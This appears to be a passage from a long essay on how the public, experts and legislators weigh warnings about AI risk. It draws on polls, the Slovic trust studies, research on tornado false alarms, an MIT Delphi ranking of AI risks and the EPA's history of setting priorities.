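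All these percentages are invented, and the 5% for warnings that require personal sacrifice is the most doubtful. The sacrifice deters people who don't mean what they say, but not people who are mistaken. If AI safety teams attract researchers who were already convinced of the danger, perhaps 25% would resign over a system that was safe. The same resignation would then raise belief that the system is dangerous to only 18%.

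### How little trust the companies have

Many Americans seem closer to the cynic. Quinnipiac University's September poll found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much". Another 21% had some, and 3% had a lot.

In the poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% must have held both views. The two are consistent, because someone who distrusts the head of an AI company will discount that person's warnings, but also their assurances that the product is safe. The poll had no questions about researchers or people who had resigned, so it can't show whether Americans who distrust chief executives would believe somebody like Jacob Coxon.

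### Is it marketing?

Coxon wrote that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, replies in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. He thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Companies that need enormous investment have to persuade people that their technology is powerful, and saying it could end civilisation makes it sound powerful.

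The timing of the warnings encouraged suspicion, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) linked the warnings to those sales and to the companies' political aims before the November elections. Stan's *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that Senator Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's share sale.

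Serazio's own research gives a reason to doubt the marketing theory. In more than seventy television commercials for AI, Serazio found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If fear sold the product, we would expect companies to use some of it in their advertisements. The theory fits investors better than customers, because an investor may be glad to hear that a company's technology is dangerously good. But investors also worry about lawsuits, regulation and delays, which become more likely when a chief executive calls the product a threat to humanity.

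### Or a bid for protective rules?

Another accusation is that the companies want *regulatory capture*, in which rules meant to protect the public end up protecting the firms they apply to. If only a few large companies can afford to meet the safety standards, they will have fewer competitors.

President Trump has made nearly the opposite argument, asking why the companies would want rules that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Either argument could be right, depending on the rule. OpenAI could easily afford a compulsory $10 million safety test, but the same test might bankrupt a start-up. A limit on how fast the most capable models improve would restrict OpenAI and Anthropic first and barely affect small companies. Judging the accusation therefore requires reading the proposals, because someone could give the same frightening speech in support of either rule.

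In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing capability improvements, which would seem to hurt the leading companies most. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A company in first place can benefit from a slowdown that keeps others from overtaking it. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine but still thinks the industry shouldn't police itself, which shows that people can believe an insider's warning without accepting the proposed remedy.

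### What the companies and their defenders reply

Amodei answers that Anthropic has long studied the risks and argued for regulation, even when that brought accusations of hype and "doomerism". An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press much the same, while an OpenAI spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

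A pause in training is better evidence than a statement because it is expensive, and a company that only wanted to sound powerful could have skipped it. Voluntary steps are harder to assess because outsiders often can't tell which ones are expensive and which the company would have taken anyway.

The fullest defence is by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the stories about hype and regulatory capture "clearly false" and offers several kinds of evidence:

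- **Researchers with no company to promote are worried too.** In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power.
- **Some people paid to speak.** Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions as well.
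- **The warnings are older than the companies.** Amodei took part in a long recorded debate about the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

This evidence refutes the idea that company leaders invented the danger to raise money. It is weaker against Serazio's argument, which accepts that the warnings may be sincere. Alexander also claims that current employees are no more likely to raise the alarm than outsiders or former employees, but a list of famous people who raised it can't show that, because it leaves out everyone who stayed quiet. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are two of the most prominent people to give warnings, but Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, isn't worried. LeCun also runs an AI company, so people who play down the risk can have a financial interest too.

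Amodei's long history of concern is good evidence that he is honest, but someone who has worried since 2013 might well have warned in 2026 whatever the latest models did. In the arithmetic above, that raises the chance of a warning when there is no danger. A change of mind is more informative, and Amodei changed his after seeing particular developments, having thought a pause premature in 2023. For the same reason, a warning from LeCun would be stronger evidence than another from Hinton.

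### When agreement looks like collusion

On 18 September 2026, four customers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, in a federal court in California for agreeing to slow down (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that competitors who jointly hold back their products break antitrust law, just as they would by jointly raising prices, because customers get less for their money.

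Most of the alleged agreement happened in public on a single day. Amodei published the essay on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably within hours. The complaint also cites the July statement that employees of several companies signed.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies control its safety. His clients therefore share the insiders' fear, but think competition offers better protection than cooperation.

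Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety requirements but didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The companies had not commented on the suit when the Associated Press reported it the next day. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had already told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption.

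The suit depends on whether the four executives reached their positions separately, which also matters to anyone deciding whether to believe their warning. A listener would be wrong to treat their statements as four independent judgments, because three of them were replying to the fourth. That doesn't make their agreement unlawful, and people can reply to an essay because they already agreed with it. But if courts treat public agreement about safety as evidence of a conspiracy, company lawyers may advise executives to say less. Warnings would then be riskier to give and more believable, and silence would be harder to interpret.

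### Trust is easier to lose than to gain

Distrust of this kind is hard to reverse. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argues that bad news destroys trust more readily than good news builds it, which he calls the asymmetry principle.

Slovic tested the idea by asking 103 college students about 45 invented news events at a nuclear power plant in their community. Some events were meant to raise trust in the plant's managers, such as a year with no reported safety problems. Others were meant to lower it, such as the discovery that officials had covered up a potential problem. For each event, the students first said whether it would increase or decrease their trust, then rated the effect from 1 (very small) to 7 (very powerful). According to *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic 1998), the students judged each event as though it were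 the only one.

The bad events had much stronger effects. In one pair of events, a medical examiner reported that people living near the plant were either less healthy or healthier than average. Half of the students gave the bad report a 6 or 7, but only 18% rated the good report that high. The only event that did much to increase trust was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down.

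The students weren't necessarily being unfair. Suppose that half of all plant managers are careful, and that careful managers have no reported problems in 95% of years, while careless ones have none in 80%. A clean year then raises the chance that a plant's managers are careful only from 50% to 54%, because clean years are common under both kinds of manager. But if a cover-up comes to light at 1% of plants with careful managers and 20% of plants with careless ones, news of a cover-up lowers that chance from 50% to about 5%.

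Even the health reports are an imperfect match. A reactor could plausibly make its neighbours ill, but nobody expects it to make them healthier, so the good report is weak evidence of good management. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from the events Slovic chose. Students imagining a plant may also react differently from people who live beside a real one.

Later research found limits to the principle. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys in which people's reactions to news depended both on whether it was good or bad and on how much they already trusted the industry. Trusting people can discount some bad news, and distrustful people can discount good news. AI companies mostly face distrustful listeners, so a year without incidents is unlikely to increase trust in them much.

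The principle also applies to what companies should disclose. A company that publishes an embarrassing incident loses some trust, but it would probably lose far more if an outsider discovered that it had hidden the incident. Insiders who keep quiet for fear of causing panic risk that larger loss.

### Do people stop listening after false alarms?

Experts often worry about "crying wolf", or losing their audience by warning of dangers that don't arrive. Tornado warnings are a good test of this, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and about three in four are false alarms. Studies of these warnings disagree about whether false alarms have this effect.

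*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false alarms, even after allowing for other differences. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share (roughly the difference between a typical area and a fairly bad one) was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The obvious explanation is that people had stopped taking shelter, but the researchers had records only of casualties, not of what people did.

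Lim, Liu and Egnoto reached a different conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person took protective action. People's beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the local record, and most people overestimated how accurate warnings were. Those who believed there were more false alarms were *more* likely to take shelter.

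*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger and colleagues, 2015), another regional survey, found that people's beliefs about the warning system's accuracy partly followed its actual record in their area. People who thought the system inaccurate trusted the weather service less and were less likely to say they would respond to a warning.

Casualty records show what happened, but unmeasured differences between places might explain the pattern. Surveys cover behaviour directly, but respondents may overstate how careful they are. The evidence supports some concern about false alarms, but not the common belief that one or two will make everybody stop listening.

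It is also uncertain how much of this applies to AI. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and people who heed it lose only a little time taking shelter. Heeding a warning about superintelligence might mean giving up useful products for years. Alabama residents may also hear several tornado warnings in a season and get used to the errors, but the public has little experience of judging AI laboratories.

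### What would count as a false alarm about extinction?

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A forecast of about 10% means that the disaster probably won't happen, so if everyone is alive in 2036, that won't show Hubinger was wrong, though many people will say it does.

Ten years without a catastrophe would be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate, even when compared with a much lower one. Suppose a listener is equally unsure whether to believe Hubinger, who puts the chance of catastrophe within a decade at 10%, or a critic who puts it at 0.1%. The probability of a safe decade is 90% if Hubinger is right and 99.9% if the critic is. After ten safe years, the listener's confidence in Hubinger should therefore fall only from 50% to about 47%. If the catastrophe did happen, nobody would be in a position to compare the forecasts.

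Precautions also make warnings about AI harder to judge. Running to a basement has no effect on a tornado, so forecasters can always find out whether it came. A warning about AI might lead developers to fix the fault, and the warning would then look foolish because the disaster did not occur.

Sceptics can fairly object that this makes warnings about extinction impossible to refute. Serazio recalls the open letter of March 2023, which called for a pause in developing more powerful AI and warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". Three and a half years later the same words were in use again, and no catastrophe had happened in between. The letter gave no date for one, so forecasters can't count it as a false alarm, but readers can reasonably ask how many decades of such letters should pass without a catastrophe before they stop believing them.

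Smaller claims are easier to test. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early system for writing text, because of the danger of misuse. It released the full version nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That comes close to a false alarm, although OpenAI had presented the delay as a precaution. If insiders say which abilities or failures they expect by a given year, listeners can at least check the steps that are supposed to lead to a catastrophe. A run of wrong predictions would be a good reason to doubt the rest of the argument.

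None of this justifies ignoring a warning merely because the disaster is unlikely. *Big bang, low bar* defends the basic risk-management rule that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. For example, people evacuate a building after a bomb threat even when it is almost certainly a hoax. But the rule does not determine how much to spend on each threat, and it gives anyone who wants attention a reason to describe the worst outcome imaginable.

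### An audience at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed an audience at Harvard University on 11 March 2026 to see how much hearing the case that AI could cause human extinction changes people's minds. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

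About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that its developers proceeded largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change because people chose from wide ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median is the midpoint of a range.

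| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, which makes sense if the arguments were new to them but already factored into the others' estimates. The fall among experts comes from only two people. All the groups started from similar estimates, so the result doesn't show that knowledge protects people from the argument.

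People who go out on a weekday evening to hear that AI will kill everyone are likely to take the idea seriously already. Before the talk, 93% of this audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters who were shown the same statement in a 2023 national poll. The study also had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may give the answer they think is expected, even anonymously. Kestin and Soares, who conducted the study, were the moderator and the speaker. The study is reasonable evidence that an hour of argument can shift some interested newcomers, at least briefly. Field's experiment, in which AI experts read short warnings, found almost no change in their views.

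### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics think warnings of extinction do damage even when people believe them, by drawing attention away from harms that are already happening. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that armies are already using AI systems to kill people while the companies talk about future threats, a focus that Shoker thinks suits Silicon Valley.

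*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run in 2024, that tested part of this claim. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI might do.

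The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for the large number of hypotheses.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI's ability to threaten humanity (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
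| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people think AI more capable of threatening humanity, by about a quarter of a step on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. Only the second experiment favoured the critics. Concern about immediate harms fell by 0.42, but the fall narrowly missed significance after correction and did not reappear in the larger third experiment. In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

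These are good experiments, with large samples and preregistered predictions, and they make it unlikely that reading about extinction stops people caring about bias or job losses. But they measured opinions minutes after people had read a few headlines, and Shoker's complaint is about what companies and politicians choose to discuss. A person can easily worry about two things at once, but newspaper front pages and legislative calendars have limited room, and Hoes and Gilardi studied neither.

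People who warn about AI may also have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when warnings are about jobs, relationships and mental health. In their view, warnings of extinction had failed to produce lasting public pressure. Some of them work for organisations that try to mobilise the public, so they know the problem well but also have a professional interest in the answer. Ten months after the study came out, Coxon's posts reached 100 million people, which showed that a warning of extinction can at least get attention.

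## How public concern and expert concern set regulatory priorities

Even a government that believed every warning would have to choose which danger to deal with first, because its money, staff and legislative time are limited. In the 1980s, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked environmental problems by risk and found that the agency's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the ranking.

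### Ranking 31 problems

EPA published the ranking in 1987 as *Unfinished Business*. Richard Morgenstern, who headed the office responsible, explains the method in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). The staff divided the environment into 31 problem areas, such as pesticide residues on food, indoor radon and abandoned hazardous waste sites. About 75 managers and experts then split into four groups and spent about nine months comparing the areas. The groups covered cancer, other illnesses, ecosystems, and losses such as damaged materials and poor visibility.

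The groups ranked problems by the danger that remained under existing controls. No problem ranked near the top of all four lists. The groups did not combine the lists, because that would have required deciding how much damage to a river is as bad as one case of cancer.

The experts had less data than they had hoped. For example, they had good information on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, which together posed a fairly high risk, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might have belonged in the same category. They had to judge whether those 30 were the worst or just the best studied. Morgenstern therefore describes the results as expert opinion rather than objective analysis.

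Some of the clearest mismatches were:

| Problem | Experts' ranking | Public concern in polls | EPA's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High | High |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Pesticides | High | Medium | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems, low for health | Low | Low |

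### Was the spending wrong?

The experts had deliberately ignored how voluntary, familiar and fairly distributed each risk was. Laypeople judge risk partly by these qualities, so the ranking was almost bound to differ from public opinion. The experts also ignored the cost of reducing each risk.

Some problems, such as water pollution from factories and cities, also ranked low because EPA had spent so much on them. Cutting the water pollution budget might have brought the danger back. But Morgenstern did not think past spending explained the low ranking of hazardous waste, where the risk seemed low even without a long history of spending. Hazardous waste is therefore the best evidence that public concern had pulled money away from larger risks.

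Public concern influenced EPA's budget mostly through Congress. The agency administered nine major laws, including the Superfund law that followed Love Canal, many of which specified what it had to do and by when. People also asked for specific actions rather than a better ranking of risks. A family living near a waste site wanted that site cleaned up, even if other sites were more dangerous.

Congress is supposed to respond to voters, so it is not necessarily a fault that federal budgets reflect public perceptions of risk. In GAO's *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by the auditors who work for Congress, a lawyer for a House committee argues that risk assessments alone are not enough to set policy. The auditors still thought that budgets relied too heavily on public perceptions.

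### What EPA did next

In 1989 EPA's new head, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to review the 1987 study's ranking of environmental problems. The board's 39-member committee made ten recommendations in *Reducing Risk* (1990), including giving ecosystems as much weight as human health, using risk to set budgets, and improving public understanding of environmental risks. The committee valued the 1987 study more for comparing the problems at all than for the accuracy of its rankings.

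Its first recommendation was that EPA focus its efforts where it could reduce risk the most, which is not always where the risk is largest. Suppose deepfake fraud costs people $50 million a year and faulty hiring software costs job applicants $30 million. One more inspector would prevent 5% of the fraud losses, or $2.5 million, but 20% of the hiring losses, or $6 million. The inspector should work on hiring software, although fraud does more damage.

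The experts changed how EPA planned, but not the laws that set most of its work. According to GAO, the agency analysed each proposed change in its 1991 budget by how much risk it would add or remove, and began quarterly reviews to find programmes that might need extra money. Without formal approval from Congress, though, it could move no more than $1 million between programmes, and only within the same appropriation. Meanwhile, EPA expected the annual cost of Superfund, including what industry and other parts of government would pay, to rise from $683 million in 1987 to more than $8 billion by 2000.

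### What AI experts put first

A similar ranking now exists for AI. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a project MIT publishes, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from many countries about 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. They held three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers.

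The experts rated each risk from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). These five had the highest average severity if governments and companies add no new safeguards:

| Risk | Average severity | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe AI | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) |
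| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) |
| Power and wealth concentrated in few hands | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) |

The order means very little, because only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth. The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different group of experts, and most of the intervals overlap.

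The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but the threshold for "catastrophe" is fairly low. It can mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale harm to something like privacy or democracy. A million deaths and $100 billion are equivalent only if a life is worth $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match.

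The financial threshold is the easiest to reach. At the 2025 rate, FBI-recorded cybercrime losses would total about $105 billion over five years. Most of that may have nothing to do with AI, but the comparison shows that an expert could expect a "catastrophe" without expecting mass death. Forecasters in an earlier tournament estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe that killed at least 800 million people, and their estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

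The probabilities also cannot be combined to find the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks are far from independent. If they were independent, eighteen risks of 10% would give an 85% chance. Some of the risks also overlap by definition. An AI system that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

In another question, every expert could choose three top concerns from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8% of experts chose them. Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so the experts agreed only a little. The way the researchers divided the risks also affected the result. For example, 22.1% chose deliberate disinformation, and 21.6% chose a separate item on the loss of a shared reality. If few experts chose both, a category combining the two would easily have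 come first.

The most useful result for a regulator may be how much the experts thought ordinary, affordable safeguards would reduce each risk. With these safeguards, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by 10 percentage points for unsafe competition (to 7%), 10 points for dangerous capabilities (to 12%), and 9 points for weapons and cyberattacks. By the test in *Reducing Risk*, these are good places to start. The larger falls may partly reflect higher initial estimates, which had more room to drop, and the researchers left each expert to imagine what the safeguards would be.

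### What the public puts first

AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled a probability sample of 2,140 Americans from 24 to 28 September 2026 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast in the United States, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was developing too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans.

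About eight in ten Americans said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), most also gave high priority to limiting environmental damage and to economic growth. About half gave high priority to innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

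People rated each priority separately, so they could call all of them very important. Even so, the gap between the top and bottom of the list is large. Republicans and Democrats largely agreed on human control, workers and innovation, but Republicans gave more weight to competing with other countries, and Democrats to the environment.

The Quinnipiac University Poll came closer to offering people a choice. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed this. When given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it.

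The experts and the public answered different questions, so only a rough comparison is possible:

| Issue | Experts | US public | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Dangerous capabilities rank among the most severe risks | About 8 in 10 call it a high priority | Broad agreement |
| Jobs | Outside the top five, but over 10% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards | About 8 in 10 call protecting workers a high priority | Public puts it higher |
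| Misuse by people | Weapons and cyberattacks are the most common top concern | 52% worry more about human misuse than about autonomous agents | Broad agreement |
| Environment | 12% chance of catastrophe even with safeguards | Most call it a high priority | Agreement, though US parties differ |
| Concentrated power | Among the most severe risks | 74% have little or no trust in AI company leaders | Possibly related worries |
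| International competition | A source of danger | Slightly under half call competing with China a high priority | Experts ask what racing could cause, the poll whether to win |

The experts' and the public's lists of AI concerns have more in common than the EPA comparison suggests. Both groups worry about control and misuse, and neither much supports developing AI as fast as possible. They differ most clearly over work. A Minnesota truck driver quoted in Fortune called job loss his main worry and imagined self-driving trucks running the interstate day and night.

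### Similar forecasts, different remedies

People who agree about a problem may still disagree about what to do. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the expectations of academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median person in every group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, the economy to grow by about 2.5% a year, and the share of adults in the labour force to fall slightly.

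The experts and the public were much less alike in the policies they preferred. The experts strongly favoured targeted measures, such as retraining workers. The public liked those too, but also supported a job guarantee, in which the government offers work to anyone who wants it, and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

Since the groups' central forecasts were so similar, the public's broader demands probably don't come only from expecting a worse economy. People may want insurance against an outcome they think unlikely. They may also doubt that retraining works, or think the government owes everyone more security. Each explanation would give a legislator a different reason to listen to the public, but the forecasts alone can't show which is right.

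The experts' estimates suggest that even rapid AI progress need not cause mass unemployment. If AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks by 2030, they expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI would account for about half of that fall, or around 10 million lost jobs. A retraining programme might be adequate if those losses came slowly and in a few occupations, but much less so if they came all at once.

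### What officials wanted in 2022 and 2023

An older survey suggests that elected officials may be closer to the experts on this question. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025). Overall, 76% thought retraining would be good for the country, but 58% rejected a universal basic income, the only AI policy a majority opposed. These officials do not write federal law, and they answered before AI could do much of what it does now.

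Officials' support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% between two surveys, one conducted before ChatGPT's release and one after. It rose most among Republicans, from 43% to 68%. ChatGPT's visibility seems to have changed officials' minds, although other events that year could have contributed.

The officials also supported less dramatic measures. Stricter data privacy rules had the most support, at 80%, and 52% wanted audits of hiring software for bias. Democrats and Republicans mostly expected similar harms and benefits from AI, but disagreed more about what government should do. Only 30% of the officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

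### Where actual rules came from

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 followed harms that almost anyone could understand. In 2023 a 14-year-old girl in Texas learned that a classmate had used AI to make fake nude pictures of her and had shared them. She and other victims campaigned for a law, and Congress passed one almost unanimously. The act made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The campaign had identifiable victims, a clear wrong to address and few opponents.

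California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, drew more on expert argument. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier and asked a group of academics and policy specialists for advice. Their report recommended that developers of the most capable models disclose more about their safety practices. The new law required large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It defined a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, although no frontier model was known to have caused such a disaster.

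Both laws had more than one cause. Campaigners had fought for years against the sharing of real intimate images, and public unease about AI presumably made it easier for California's legislators to follow expert advice. The timing of an incident can also be misleading. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, was drafted before the news of the Hugging Face attack.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It used export controls, which restrict what people in other countries can buy or use. The order came a month before the July incidents, so they can't have prompted it. It didn't stop Americans from using the models. Because it kept a powerful technology from foreigners, the order fits the goal of international competition better than the goal of protecting workers. Relatively few Americans rated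 international competition highly.

Two days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had closed a survey on when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The experts put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The June order did not count because the models were already public.

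Some forecasters expected a restriction soon, citing Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold a Mythos model voluntarily and EU AI Act enforcement powers that would take effect in August 2026. Others expected a longer wait because they thought voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product rather than whether a company can release it. If they are right, one company's caution may delay a law that would require its competitors to be equally cautious.

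### The last incident and the quiet harm

A law passed in response to an incident tends to address only that kind of incident. The Take It Down Act helps people whose faces appear in fake sexual images, but not a grandmother tricked by a cloned voice into sending money. A rule prompted by the July break-ins might require companies to isolate their test systems better, which would be sensible but wouldn't help workers whose shifts an algorithm keeps cutting.

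A narrow law can still be a good one, and legislators often need an incident to see what existing rules lack. The main problem is what they neglect while they write it, because each new alarm can use up committee time, inspectors and political goodwill even when the previous problem is larger and still unsolved.

The EPA made the opposite mistake with indoor radon, giving it little effort even though the agency's experts ranked it high for cancer risk. Because radon is a natural gas found in people's homes, there was no company to blame and no dramatic accident to report. Some AI harms, such as biased hiring decisions, could be neglected in the same way. Many Americans worry about them, but without an incident, legislators have little reason to act now rather than later.

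Experts can also overlook less visible harms. In the Delphi study, unhealthy reliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' top concerns, but only 20th when specialists rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the first ranking may reflect vivid stories, or that the specialists may have missed harm that is hard to express in deaths and dollars. They cannot tell which explanation is correct.

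A neglected problem is not necessarily a large one, so it often makes sense to measure it before writing a detailed rule. Morgenstern suspected that the first money spent on a neglected problem would do more good than extra money spent on a familiar one, because research and public information are cheap ways to begin. EPA had not tested this, but it seems at least as plausible for AI. For example, a labour agency could study rejected job applications for much less than it would cost to inspect every employer.

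Neglect of a risk is probably harder to correct than overreaction. If a law overreacts to an incident, companies will complain about its costs and legislators can amend it. But a person wrongly rejected by a computer can't complain about its decision if they don't know it made one. This argument is weaker when a law creates a large permanent programme, as Superfund did, because the people who benefit will defend its budget.

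### Why popular rules can fail to become law

If public concern set priorities directly, Americans would probably already have a broad federal law on AI safety. Hatz and colleagues described Congress as the main obstacle because its members could not agree on what to pass. The number of AI bills in Congress rose from 88 in 2022 to 181 in 2023. States were more active, with 191 bills in 2023, but they enacted only 14, many of which covered a single issue, such as deepfakes in political advertising.

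By autumn 2026 the public, many experts and some company leaders wanted AI to develop more slowly. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared that China would gain an advantage. Only 31% of Americans approved of his handling of AI, according to Labow, but public disapproval isn't enough to pass a bill, and legislators can't tell from it which bill to pass. "Independent safety standards" could mean a short list of tests or a licence for every powerful model, and some of the 86% who support such standards would oppose one version or the other.

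The parties also have little to gain from the issue. In the same poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. A senator who spent a year on a safety law could not count on gaining many voters. The homeowners at Love Canal were far fewer than the Americans who now support AI safety standards, but they knew exactly what they wanted, and officials knew they would keep asking for it.

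## Who should decide, and how oversight can use both kinds of judgment

A legislature that cannot agree on a safety rule can delegate the job of writing one, and scholars have argued for decades about who should get that job. Some would let experts decide and protect them from swings in public alarm. Others think this would take away a choice that belongs to the public. Most of this debate was about chemicals and power plants, for which regulators had a good deal of data. With AI, the experts disagree about the largest risks, companies hold much of the evidence, and there have been few serious accidents to learn from.

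### A body above the panic

Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who joined the US Supreme Court a year later, made the case for experts in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993). He argued that frightened voters push Congress into rigid laws, that regulators facing uncertain science choose cautious assumptions, and that the two reinforce each other. Agencies then spend heavily on removing the last traces of a small risk. One of his examples is a waste site in New Hampshire where no children played because it was a swamp. The site was already clean enough for children to eat a little of its soil 70 days a year without significant harm, and making it clean enough for 245 days would cost $9.3 million.

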